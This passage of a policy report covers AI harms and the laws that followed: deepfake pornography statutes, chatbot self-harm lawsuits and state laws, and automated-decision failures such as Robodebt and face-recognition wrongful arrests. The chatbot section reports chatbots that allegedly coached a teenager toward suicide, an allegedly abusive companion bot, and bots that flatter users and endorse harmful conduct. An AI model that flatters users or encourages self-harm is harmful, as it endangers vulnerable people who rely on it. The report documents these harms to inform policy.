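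The first person convicted under the Act was a 37-year-old man from Columbus, Ohio, who pleaded guilty in April 2026. He had more than 24 AI platforms and over 100 web-based AI models on his phone. According to U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Ohio's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, he targeted at least six women. He sent fake pornographic videos of one to her co-workers and threatened to circulate images of others unless their mothers sent him nude photographs. He also made sexual videos using the faces of local boys. Meigs Independent Press' *Columbus man sentenced to 15 years for cyberstalking, creating AI-generated obscene material* reports that he received 15 years in prison. The Act's own maximum is two years for images of adults and three for images of minors, so most of the sentence must rest on the other charges,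 cyberstalking and producing obscene images of children.

Atherton lists two more prosecutions under the Act, one of a New Jersey man who allegedly published hundreds of albums of deepfake pornography and one of a man in Texas. All three cases involve conduct that was unusually extensive or violent, or publication to the general public, so they give little indication of how prosecutors will treat a teenager who sends one fake picture to a group chat.

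### The European ban

The EU ban targets the tools. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) reports that lawmakers agreed on it after global outrage over Grok. They could move quickly because they could add the ban to a package of AI Act amendments that the European Commission had proposed in November 2025, mainly to simplify and delay the Act's rules. According to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026), the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. The ban began to apply on 2 December.

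The EU AI Act prohibits selling, putting into service or using an AI system that makes realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the text, which has a parallel clause on child sexual abuse material. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), the ban also covers systems that weren't designed to make such images but are sold without reasonable safety measures to prevent them, so it can apply to general image generators like Grok.

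| | Take It Down Act | EU ban |
|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | Publishing intimate images without consent, and leaving them online after a request | Selling or using AI systems that make them |
| Real images | Covered | Not covered |
| In effect | May 2025 for individuals, May 2026 for platforms | December 2026 |
| Maximum penalty for companies | $53,088 per violation | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |

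On the first day of the EU's ban on AI nudification apps, the European Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop the apps from spreading, according to the Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. National authorities and the EU's AI Office will enforce the ban, and individuals can complain to them or go to court.

Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online in the EU on the afternoon the ban took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The finding comes from a German think tank's research, commissioned by Green members of the European Parliament. The ten sites drew more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. A first-day check is little evidence of how enforcement will go, but it shows that the ban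 alone did not make most of the leading sites leave.

### Free speech and over-removal

Critics of these laws mostly accept that the harm is real. Miers calls nonconsensual intimate imagery "a serious and gendered harm" and the Take It Down Act "a weapon of mass censorship" in the same passage. Critics object that a platform can be penalized for leaving up an illegal image but not for deleting a lawful one in good faith. It has 48 hours to decide and no easy way to check whether a picture is fake or the person consented, so its safest policy is to delete whatever anyone reports. People could then file false requests to remove consensual adult material, satire or news photographs.

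Supporters can answer that the Act applies only to intimate images, and that a request needs a signature and a statement that the person believes in good faith that the image is nonconsensual. Speed also matters, because an image can be copied many times before a court hears the case. A platform can restore a lawful post it removed by mistake, but a victim can't recall an image that has spread through a school. This is a good argument for fast removal, but a weaker one for having no penalty for false requests, because Congress could add a penalty without slowing removals. Figures on how many requests platforms receive and refuse, and how many removals they later reverse, would show how serious the problem is, but enforcement began only about six months ago, so there has been little time to collect them.

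Bans on nudification tools may also violate the First Amendment. xAI sued in July 2026 to block Minnesota's ban. In *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, Masnick (2026) argues that people should shun both nudify apps and Grok's use for this purpose, but that the Minnesota law is so badly drafted and overbroad that it is "pretty clearly unconstitutional". A narrower law might survive. The supreme courts of Vermont, Illinois and Minnesota have upheld laws against sharing real intimate images without consent, partly because such images expose private facts. Deepfakes don't expose private facts, so states may have to defend laws against them on the basis of harm to the victim's dignity and safety instead.

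### How many people are affected

The AIID records few sexual deepfake incidents considering how common they appear to be. It added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, of which Atherton groups 12 (8%) under sexual abuse and intimate images. The 12 include school cases in Texas, Illinois and Tasmania.

Survey results are very different. Thorn, an American child-protection organisation, surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 in late 2024, and about 6% said someone had made a deepfake nude of them. If the same rate held for all Americans of that age, roughly two million people would be affected. In an earlier academic survey by Umbach and colleagues, 2.2% of more than 16,000 adults in ten countries reported being victims of sexual deepfakes.

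Neither percentage is precise. Some victims never learn that an image exists, which makes the figures too low. Careless answers inflate them, which matters most when the true rate is small. If one respondent in a hundred ticked the wrong box, that could account for almost half of a 2.2% result. But even if Thorn's figure were ten times too high, about 200,000 young Americans would have been victims.

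Most of these cases are unlikely to reach a database built from news reports. Victims may not come forward because they are ashamed or afraid of drawing more viewers to the image. Schools and courts keep children's names private, and nobody may know which app produced the picture. A case that does become public usually gets a single entry, as the New Jersey case did even though it involved hundreds of albums. Mengesha and colleagues use sexual deepfakes as their example of a harm so widespread that incident reporting can't measure it, and they recommend surveys and platform data instead.

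### What reports to child-protection bodies measure

Platform data have a different weakness, which became obvious in 2025. American companies must report child sexual abuse material they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), but the law does not require them to search for it. NCMEC has counted reports connected with generative AI since 2023.

| Year | Reports connected with generative AI |
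|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,700 |
| 2024 | 67,000 |
| 2025 | 1.5 million |

Amazon's AI services sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports. The company had scanned material collected to train AI models, looking for matches with known images of real victims. According to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Amazon said that none of its reports concerned AI-generated images. Amazon set the matching threshold low to avoid missing anything, and a spokesperson says in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI* (2026) that this produces "a high percentage of false positives".

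Nearly 80% of the 485,000 AI-related reports of child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2025 involved neither AI-generated material nor attempts to make it, according to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*. The rise in reports mostly reflected one company's decision to scan its training data. For months, many people took the figures as evidence of a surge in AI-generated abuse. The New York Times, which had reported the total, corrected its description of the reports, but the correction still implied that they all involved AI-generated material or attempts to make it.

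Without Amazon, about 400,000 reports remain for 2025, six times the 2024 total. These still cover very different things. NCMEC's *The work never stops* lists more than 12,000 reports of abuse material in training data and over 7,000 of users who made or possessed AI-generated material. NCMEC also counts 30,000 or more reports of users who tried to make such material by uploading a file. The 7,000 are the closest to what most readers would understand by "AI-generated child abuse material", and they make up under half a percent of the headline figure, which includes Amazon's reports.

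The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, offers a better check because its analysts examine the material themselves. They confirmed 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. The foundation searches for material as well as taking reports, so part of the increase could reflect where its staff looked. But that is unlikely to explain a more than 250-fold rise in a year when AI video tools improved greatly.

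### Why the laws came late

Nearly six years passed between the Deeptrace count and the Take It Down Act. One explanation is that legislators took the harm less seriously because its victims were women. All the victims in the 2019 data were women, and most press attention went to political deepfakes, which had produced few cases. Yet California legislated on both kinds at once, and more states later banned sexual deepfakes than political ones. The slow pace of legislation before 2024 could suggest that lawmakers undervalued these victims, but it was just as slow for political deepfakes.

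New statutes were necessary because many laws against sharing intimate images covered only real ones. This gap does not explain the delay well, since it should have made legislation more urgent, and Virginia closed part of it in 2019 by amending an existing law. Imposing duties on platforms was harder because the federal liability shield, which later defeated California's platform rules on election deepfakes, left states little power to do so. Victims who wanted a platform to act therefore had to wait for Congress.

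The spread of easy-to-use tools fits the timing best. In 2019 one service needed 250 photographs of the target and two days to produce a video, and Fortune (2019) reported that high-quality deepfakes still took skill and experience. IEEE Spectrum's *World's First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web* described the available code as hard to use and convincing only for pornography. DeepNude was an early exception, and its website had about 545,000 visits in its launch month. The ten leading nudification sites of October 2026 together had about 70 times as many. By 2023 a teenager could make a fake nude from a classmate's public profile, and the victims now included children whose parents could testify before Congress.

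Legislators should have acted on sexual deepfakes before the tools became easier to use. Deepfake pornography already had more than 134 million views in 2019, and the women in it would have benefited from a right to have it removed. That figure was available to legislators, but most acted only after deepfake pornography began to appear in ordinary schools.

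## Chatbots and self-harm

Legislators moved much faster on chatbots and self-harm than they had on sexual deepfakes. Journalists had written little about the risk by October 2024, when a Florida mother sued a chatbot company over her son's suicide. In the first half of 2026 alone, American states passed 14 laws on companion chatbots, conversational AI systems designed or used for a continuing personal relationship. Nobody had a reliable count of the people these systems had harmed or helped.

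### The least-covered risk

Human-computer interaction appeared in 9.3% of articles in the six-country news sample for 2022 to 2024, fewer than any other domain. Allaham and colleagues found the largest share in the United Kingdom, at 10.8%. Self-harm can account for only part of this coverage, because the domain includes every kind of overreliance on AI. For example, left-leaning American outlets wrote about doctors who accept an AI system's output too readily, and right-leaning outlets wrote about AI weakening human relationships.

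In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported that a man had died by suicide after weeks of conversations with a chatbot on the app Chai, and that his widow blamed the chatbot. American legislators took up the issue only after deaths in the United States.

### Lawsuits, inquiries and the first laws

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, dies by suicide after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot |
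| October 2024 | His mother, Megan Garcia, sues Character.AI |
| May 2025 | New York passes the first state law on companion chatbots |
| August 2025 | The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April, sue OpenAI |
| September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission opens an inquiry into several chatbot companies, and a Senate subcommittee hears from Garcia and Raine's father |
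| October 2025 | California passes its first law |
| November 2025 | Seven more suits against OpenAI, on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died |
| January 2026 | Character.AI and Google agree to settle suits over teenagers' suicides and mental health |
| June 2026 | Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI |
| July 2026 | The year's total reaches 14 state laws, from more than 100 bills |
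| September–October 2026 | California and New York pass stricter laws, and eight more states sue OpenAI |

Garcia alleges that her son had an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship with the chatbot, according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI*. The Raines allege that ChatGPT coached their son in planning his death. OpenAI denies responsibility and wrote in a November 2025 court filing that ChatGPT had directed the Raines' son to seek help more than 100 times.

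No verdict has settled these claims. The Character.AI settlement ended the cases without a ruling on fault. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counts 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reported on 1 December that families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible.

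The eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI on 14 October make a different main claim, that the company promised safety while selling a harmful product (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). A state may therefore be able to win without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death. The complaints also cite dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions and the collection of children's data without proper consent.

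Seven of the eight attorneys general suing OpenAI are Republicans, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI replied that it has age-specific protections that many competitors lack and that rules should apply to the whole industry.

Politicians have sometimes presented allegations as fact. *A Victory for Children*, a press release from Senator Steve Padilla's office about the California bill named after Raine, says that he died "after coaching by ChatGPT", although the court had not yet decided his parents' case.

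### What the laws require

New York and California passed the only two companion chatbot laws of 2025, and Brennen finds that most of the 2026 laws build on them. Operators have to tell users that the chatbot is not human and address risks such as self-harm and sexual content involving minors.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) describes California's 2025 law. Operators must have a protocol to prevent content that promotes suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell them at least every three hours that the chatbot is AI and remind them to take a break. The law covers any system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across conversations. That could include a general chatbot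 such as ChatGPT, but the law exempts customer service bots and video game characters.

On the day he signed that law, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill. It would have stopped companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, or engage in sexual conversations. The bill's sponsor, Common Sense Media, then joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure. They dropped it after child-safety and civil society groups objected, saying the legislature should write the rules.

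Of the states that acted in the first half of 2026, eight had Republican governors and legislatures and six had Democratic ones. (Other counts are slightly lower, probably because Brennen includes "similar laws".) The parties agreed on warnings and self-harm protocols, but Republican-backed bills were more likely to include strong age verification and parental oversight.

Some states went much further than others. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), a summary by a group that lobbies for startups, describes a Tennessee law that makes it a serious felony to knowingly train AI to provide emotional support or simulate human conversation. Tennessee also commissioned a study of how to regulate chatbots. Maine banned therapy chatbots, and Georgia's law covers chatbots embedded in other platforms. Oregon's law lets individuals sue, as California's 2025 law already did, though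 Engine calls Oregon's the first to do so.

California and New York have since passed two broader laws.

| | California, 2025 | California, 2026 | New York, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 13 October 2025 | 10 September 2026 | 28 October 2026 |
| Main duties begin | January 2026 | July 2027 | January 2027 |
| Self-harm | Prevention protocol and crisis referrals | Also notice to parents of a credible, imminent threat | Ban on features that encourage it |
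| Age checks | None | Age bracket supplied by the device or app store | Several methods, at least one without government ID |
| Oversight | Annual reports from July 2027 | Risk assessments, independent audits and incident reports | Complaints portal run by the attorney general |
| Enforcement | Injured users can claim at least $1,000 per violation | Families can sue over some violations | Penalties of up to $25,000 per violation |

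The 2026 California law also sets time limits that only a parent can change, and makes companies liable if they fail to take reasonable steps against excessive flattery, romantic roleplay and emotional manipulation. It passed 39 to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly. OpenAI supported it, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). Newsom signed a separate four-year moratorium on AI chatbot toys for children under 16, according to DanvilleSanRamon. With these laws, two large Democratic states adopted the age checks that Republicans had favoured, and California adopted parental controls too.

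New York's law instead bans 12 broad categories of chatbot behaviour, such as pretending to be human. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, quotes the policy analyst Justine Gluck, who finds it unclear where ordinary conversation ends and prohibited behaviour begins. Companies have about two months to determine where that boundary lies.

### How many conversations go wrong

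Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate from public data how many conversations there were in which Americans sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them. Their estimate has three steps.

1. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025, roughly 18% of them in the United States. Dividing by ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the main AI services gives about 34 million weekly American users of all chatbots at the start of the period and 243 million at the end.
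2. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Applying that rate to every week gives about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
3. OpenAI also published test results for successive models. From these, the researchers estimated that 60% of responses were "undesired" until July 2025, 20% in August and September, after the release of GPT-5, and 8% from October, after an update.

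| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| With undesired responses | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with undesired responses | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

The total therefore rose by about two-thirds while the rate fell by almost half. Both results depend on several assumptions:

- Users of other services raise the subject of suicide as often as ChatGPT users do, and those services respond as well or as badly as ChatGPT.
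- The 0.15% figure, published in October 2025, holds for the whole of 2024 and 2025. All the growth in relevant conversations therefore comes from growth in users.
- Responses were as poor in early 2024 as they were with GPT-4o, the oldest model for which OpenAI gave results.
- OpenAI's tests, which used "challenging" conversations, represent ordinary ones.
- People use the default model, have one relevant conversation a week, and get equally good responses in short and long conversations.

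Testing with difficult conversations probably makes the totals too high. If ordinary conversations went wrong half as often as the test conversations in both years, the totals would halve but the trend would not change. The missing data from early 2024 are a bigger problem for the trend, because if the true share for 2024 was 33% instead of 60%, the rate did not fall.

The assumption about other services matters most, because ChatGPT's share of traffic fell to about 60% by the end of 2025. Character.AI, which is popular with teenagers, had 45 million monthly users that year, and its characters tend to agree with users. If ChatGPT handled two-thirds of the relevant conversations in 2025 and every other service's rate of undesired responses stayed at 60%, the overall rate would have been about 42%, higher than the published estimate but still well below 60%.

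Mengesha and colleagues allowed for error by assuming that each harm figure had a 95% chance of being within a factor of two of the truth, and each exposure figure a 95% chance of being within a factor of 1.5. They then simulated many possible combinations of these figures. Exposure grew while harm per conversation fell in 58.6% of the simulations, a pattern they call "mitigating". Both grew in 9.8% ("escalating"), and the other 31.6% were "unclassifiable" because at least one trend was too flat to count as rising or falling. A fall in harm per conversation is therefore the most likely result but far from certain, and the error margins are themselves rough judgments.

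Annual totals also hide a change during 2025, which the method cannot detect. The same inputs give these weekly figures, if the number of users grew steadily through the year:

| | Relevant conversations per week | Undesired share | Undesired per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 51,000 | 60% | 31,000 |
| July 2025 | about 250,000 | 60% | about 150,000 |
| December 2025 | 365,000 | 8% | 29,000 |

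On these figures, the weekly total peaked in the summer of 2025 and returned to its early 2024 level by December. But if other services had not improved at all, the December total would be roughly 100,000, which is lower than in July but three times as high as in January 2024.

### A handful of recorded cases

The incident databases contain almost no cases of self-harm linked to chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues found two matching incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) for 2024, both suicides, and 12 for 2025. Only six of the 12 were individual cases. Three were safety tests in which a chatbot gave bad responses, and three were general accounts, including OpenAI's statement about suicidal users. Because two of the general accounts covered thousands of people, the estimated number of harms rose from two in 2024 to at least 10,014 in 2025.

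The OECD monitor's 77 matches for 2025 contained only three distinct cases, involving four people, and its eight matches for 2024 contained one case. The database counts and the estimate can't be converted into each other because the databases mostly record deaths and injuries that reached the news, whereas the estimate counts poor responses, many of which may have done no harm.

Daniel Atherton, the AIID's editor, told Booth that growing media scrutiny explains part of the recent rise in AI incidents (*What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, 2026). This applies especially to deaths linked to chatbots, because a family that reads about one lawsuit may look through a relative's conversations for the first time.

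### Do chatbots cause, worsen or relieve distress?

OpenAI's 0.15% of 850 million weekly users would be about 1.3 million people a week. That does not mean ChatGPT made them suicidal, because about one American adult in twenty has serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, and distress may lead people to seek out a chatbot. In an October 2025 survey cited by Mengesha and colleagues, 35% of American adults under 50 used AI tools at least weekly for mental health support.

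Some chatbots can relieve mental health symptoms. In a 2025 trial at Dartmouth College, Heinz, Jacobson and colleagues gave access to Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, to a randomly chosen half (approximately) of 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders. After four weeks, users' depression symptoms had fallen by 51% on average, much more than in the group on a waiting list. But staff monitored Therabot's conversations, and comparison with a waiting list cannot show whether the chatbot works better than other kinds of attention. The trial also provides little evidence about general chatbots. As of May 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration had not approved any chatbot to treat a mental health disorder.

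Evidence that general chatbots cause harm is weaker than the lawsuits might suggest. In a trial published in 2025 by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most reported more loneliness and emotional dependence and less contact with other people. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot and conversation at random, but participants chose how long to use ChatGPT, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the reverse.

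Experiments on flattery come closer to showing cause and effect. The California Assembly committee's analysis cites a Stanford study in which chatbots endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did. After one conversation with a flattering chatbot, participants were more convinced they were right and less willing to repair a conflict. These results support the claim that chatbots can reinforce bad judgments, but a quarrel with a friend is very different from a suicidal crisis.

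None of these studies could measure an effect on suicide, which is too rare to study in a few hundred people over a month. National statistics are not sensitive enough either, because about 49,000 Americans die by suicide each year and 100 deaths caused or prevented by chatbots would change that total by only 0.2%. The best evidence indicates that some specialised chatbots help and that flattering ones pose a risk, but it is not enough to estimate how many lives have been lost or saved.

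The annual reports that California will require from chatbot operators starting in July 2027 may help a little. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243* describes an early version of the 2025 law that would have made operators count how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often a chatbot raised the subject itself. The final law requires them to report the number of crisis referrals instead. That number will rise if more users are in danger or if companies get better at noticing them.

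### What lawmakers responded to

Lawmakers responded mainly to a few identifiable victims. No estimate of the total or the rate existed when they passed the first laws. New York acted in May 2025 and California on 13 October, two weeks before OpenAI published its 0.15% figure. Padilla had introduced the California bill in January 2025, before Raine's death, and Garcia campaigned for it.

Victims were even more prominent in 2026. California named its new law after Raine. A picture in Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026) shows his mother holding his photograph at an event for the new laws. When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed that state's law, she read out a letter from a Californian mother whose 16-year-old son had died. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119* cites "several high-profile incidents" as a reason for the bill.

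Growing use also played a part. The legislators who wrote California's 2026 law pointed out that more children were using chatbots, and Padilla wanted to avoid a repeat of "the social media disaster". A federal order that exempted child-safety laws may have made the subject safer for states to legislate on. A rising rate of harm is the least plausible explanation, since the only available estimate suggests the rate was falling by the time most states acted.

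The laws can explain little of that fall, because the largest improvement in the estimate came with GPT-5, which OpenAI released almost three weeks before the Raines sued and months before either state's 2025 law took effect. Publicity from earlier cases may have encouraged OpenAI to improve its models, but its own testing may have done so too.

A few well-known cases can still be a good reason to legislate. They revealed a possible danger in products with hundreds of millions of users, and millions of poor responses a year would justify action even if the rate of such responses was falling. But the attention given to particular victims did affect whom the laws protect. The best-known cases involved teenagers, and the newest rules in California and New York mostly protect minors, although six of the seven people in the November 2025 suits were adults.

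## Automated decisions by governments and employers

As chatbot harms gained attention, debates about AI focused less on discrimination and mistakes by the systems that governments, police forces and employers use to make decisions about people. These older harms had been central to the debates in the late 2010s. New cases kept appearing, but by 2026 these harms made up a shrinking share of recorded incidents, Colorado had repealed the first broad state law against them, and the European Union had postponed its own rules.

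### How discrimination reached the agenda

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of COMPAS, software that some American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. ProPublica's reporters compared the scores of more than 7,000 people in Broward County, Florida, with their criminal records over the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black people and 23.5% of white people as medium or high risk.

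Northpointe, which sold the software, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims can be true. Suppose 50 of 100 people in one group reoffend and 20 of 100 in another, and a tool flags 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second. If 60% of the people flagged in each group reoffend, the tool has wrongly flagged 20 of the 50 people who did not reoffend in the first group (40%), but only 8 of the 80 in the second (10%). The dispute made algorithmic bias widely known but did not settle how to define it.

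Attention then turned to software that analyzes faces. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology studied face matching, a different task that police use to identify suspects, and found that many algorithms also produced far more false matches for some groups than for others. Also in 2019, San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition.

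### Two benefits scandals

The largest documented harms came from welfare systems. For years the Dutch tax authority accused parents of childcare benefit fraud, often over small paperwork errors, and demanded that they repay everything they had received, in many cases tens of thousands of euros. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the next month. By 2025 the authorities had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

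AI was one cause among several. A self-learning model scored applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials examined those with the highest scores. Lacking Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score, which the Dutch Data Protection Authority found unlawful and discriminatory. But the model only selected files, and officials made the accusations. The all-or-nothing repayments came from a harsh reading of the law, and some of the worst investigations began with suspicions about particular childcare agencies rather than with a score.

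Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, calculated welfare debts by averaging income and used no machine learning. It took a benefit recipient's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then spent six months out of work would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when they had no income and had correctly claimed benefits. Recipients had to disprove the resulting debts, sometimes with payslips that were years old.

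The Federal Court found in 2021 that the Australian government's Robodebt scheme had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "crude and cruel" and "neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the scheme's method of averaging income might be unlawful, so the failure had little to do with opaque software. On a strict definition, Robodebt is not an AI incident, though the AI Incident Database (AIID) includes it.

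### Wrongful arrests after face matches

Police in the United States have wrongly arrested at least 15 people after false face matches, according to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) announcement *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (June 2026). The known total is probably at least 16, because the ACLU's list of states leaves out Kentucky, where Florence police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of check fraud.

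In *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, Yu and Wessler name 14 of these people and give the dates of their arrests. These 14 arrests and Osorio's are spread evenly over time.

| Year of arrest | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known wrongful arrests | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The figures for recent years may still rise, because cases can take a long time to surface. Kimberlee Williams, of Oklahoma, spent six months in jail after her arrest in June 2021 for bank fraud in Maryland, a state she had never visited. The ACLU added her case to its list almost five years later. Maryland police had not told the court that a face match led them to her.

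A face search compares a suspect's picture with a large collection of photographs and returns the people who look most like the suspect. If one comparison in a million produces a false match, a search of ten million photographs will return about ten innocent lookalikes. Police may then put one of them in a photo line-up with people who resemble the suspect less, and the witness tends to choose the lookalike. That choice appears to confirm the match independently, but it is based on the same resemblance that produced the match. Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven wrongful arrests to line-ups of this kind.

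Police often had evidence that should have stopped the arrests. Robert Dillon, a Florida crabber, lived more than 300 miles from the restaurant where a man had tried to lure a child. A worker there had described the suspect as a regular customer, but the police left this out of their warrant application, according to Dillon's lawsuit. Trevis Williams was eight inches taller than the man New York police were looking for. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that US marshals arrested Angela Lipps at gunpoint over a bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, while she was babysitting four young children in Tennessee. Fargo's police first said they had used the right safeguards. A week later their chief apologised and announced new rules, according to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026).

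Most of the known victims are Black, and Yu and Wessler cite studies in which face recognition produced more false matches for people of colour. *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*, in the trade publication Biometric Update, notes that the best algorithms now show very small differences between groups, and places most of the blame on police who ignore their own procedures. Better algorithms would produce fewer false matches, but police could still treat the remaining ones as proof. Police took the same shortcuts with Kimberlee Williams and Dillon, who are both white.

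The known wrongful arrests are almost certainly an undercount. A Washington Post investigation found 23 police departments with detailed records of face searches. Fifteen of those departments had arrested people without any independent evidence linking them to the crime, according to Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics*. Some of those people were presumably guilty, so the finding shows how common the practice is, not how many innocent people were arrested. No national count of searches exists, but Clearview AI, which supplies one of the search systems, told the BBC in 2023 that American police had used it nearly a million times. If one in 10,000 of those searches had led to a wrongful arrest, there would have been about 100 from Clearview's system alone.

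On 6 November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the detective denies wrongdoing. The ruling does not decide what the detective did.

### Hiring software and military targeting

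Rejected job applicants seldom learn that software played any part in the decision, so they are in a weaker position than people whom police wrongly arrest. In January 2026, applicants sued Eightfold, whose software rates candidates for large employers, alleging that it had scored them in secret. They sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law that lets people see and correct reports that others use to judge them, so they do not have to prove that the scores were biased. Proving bias would require data on other applicants that only Eightfold and its customers hold. Eightfold said it uses data that candidates share or its customers provide.

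In the deadliest case, an American strike hit a school in Minab on 28 February 2026, at the start of the US-Israeli war on Iran, and killed about 120 children. Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled system, had helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Press reports citing US officials attribute the school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so it is still unknown whether AI contributed to the choice of target.

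### One entry for many victims

As with fraud, an incident count hides how much these cases differ in size. Each row below is a single incident in the AIID.

| AIID entry | People directly affected |
|---|---|
| Robodebt | About 433,000 |
| Dutch childcare benefits | More than 40,000 parents |
| Discord's automated moderation wrongly banned users over harmless images | More than 8,000 |
| Strike on the school in Minab | About 120 children killed |
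| Fake video of two Kosovo politicians walking hand in hand | 2 |

Robodebt and the Kosovo video each count as one incident, although Robodebt affected almost 300 times as many people as there were incidents in the whole database in June 2026. Atherton's summer list also has separate IDs for the Minab strike and for the chatbots that wrongly identified a real photograph of the school's graveyard.

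The number of recorded incidents also depends on how journalists group cases in their stories. Dillon and Kimberlee Williams each have an entry in the AI Incident Database, but another entry, based on one report, names seven wrongly arrested people. The OECD monitor grouped at least eight arrests into one event, *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025). Another OECD event, *AI Misidentification Leads to False Arrests and Wrongful Detentions in U.S. Policing* (2026), combines the jailing of a Tennessee grandmother with an unrelated case in Baltimore, where a camera system mistook something a student was carrying for a gun.

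Counting victims instead would also distort the record, because a ban from Discord would count as much as a death. A useful record would show both how many people were affected and how severe the harm was. But many entries give no number of victims, and in MIT's pilot study two trained reviewers agreed only loosely on severity. The problem is worst for automated decisions by institutions, because one rule or model can be applied to hundreds of thousands of people.

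### The falling share

Before 2023, facial recognition, driverless cars and content moderation algorithms were among the systems that appeared most often in the AIID. Booth reports that incidents involving deepfake video have since outnumbered all three combined. The discrimination and toxicity domain fell from 22% of incidents in the older classification to 16% in June 2026. The total grew by 510 incidents between those counts, and only 24 of them belong to that domain, if the older entries kept their labels. These figures understate the fall in discrimination's share, because toxic content has made up a growing part of the domain since 2020, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative.

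### Colorado's law and its replacement

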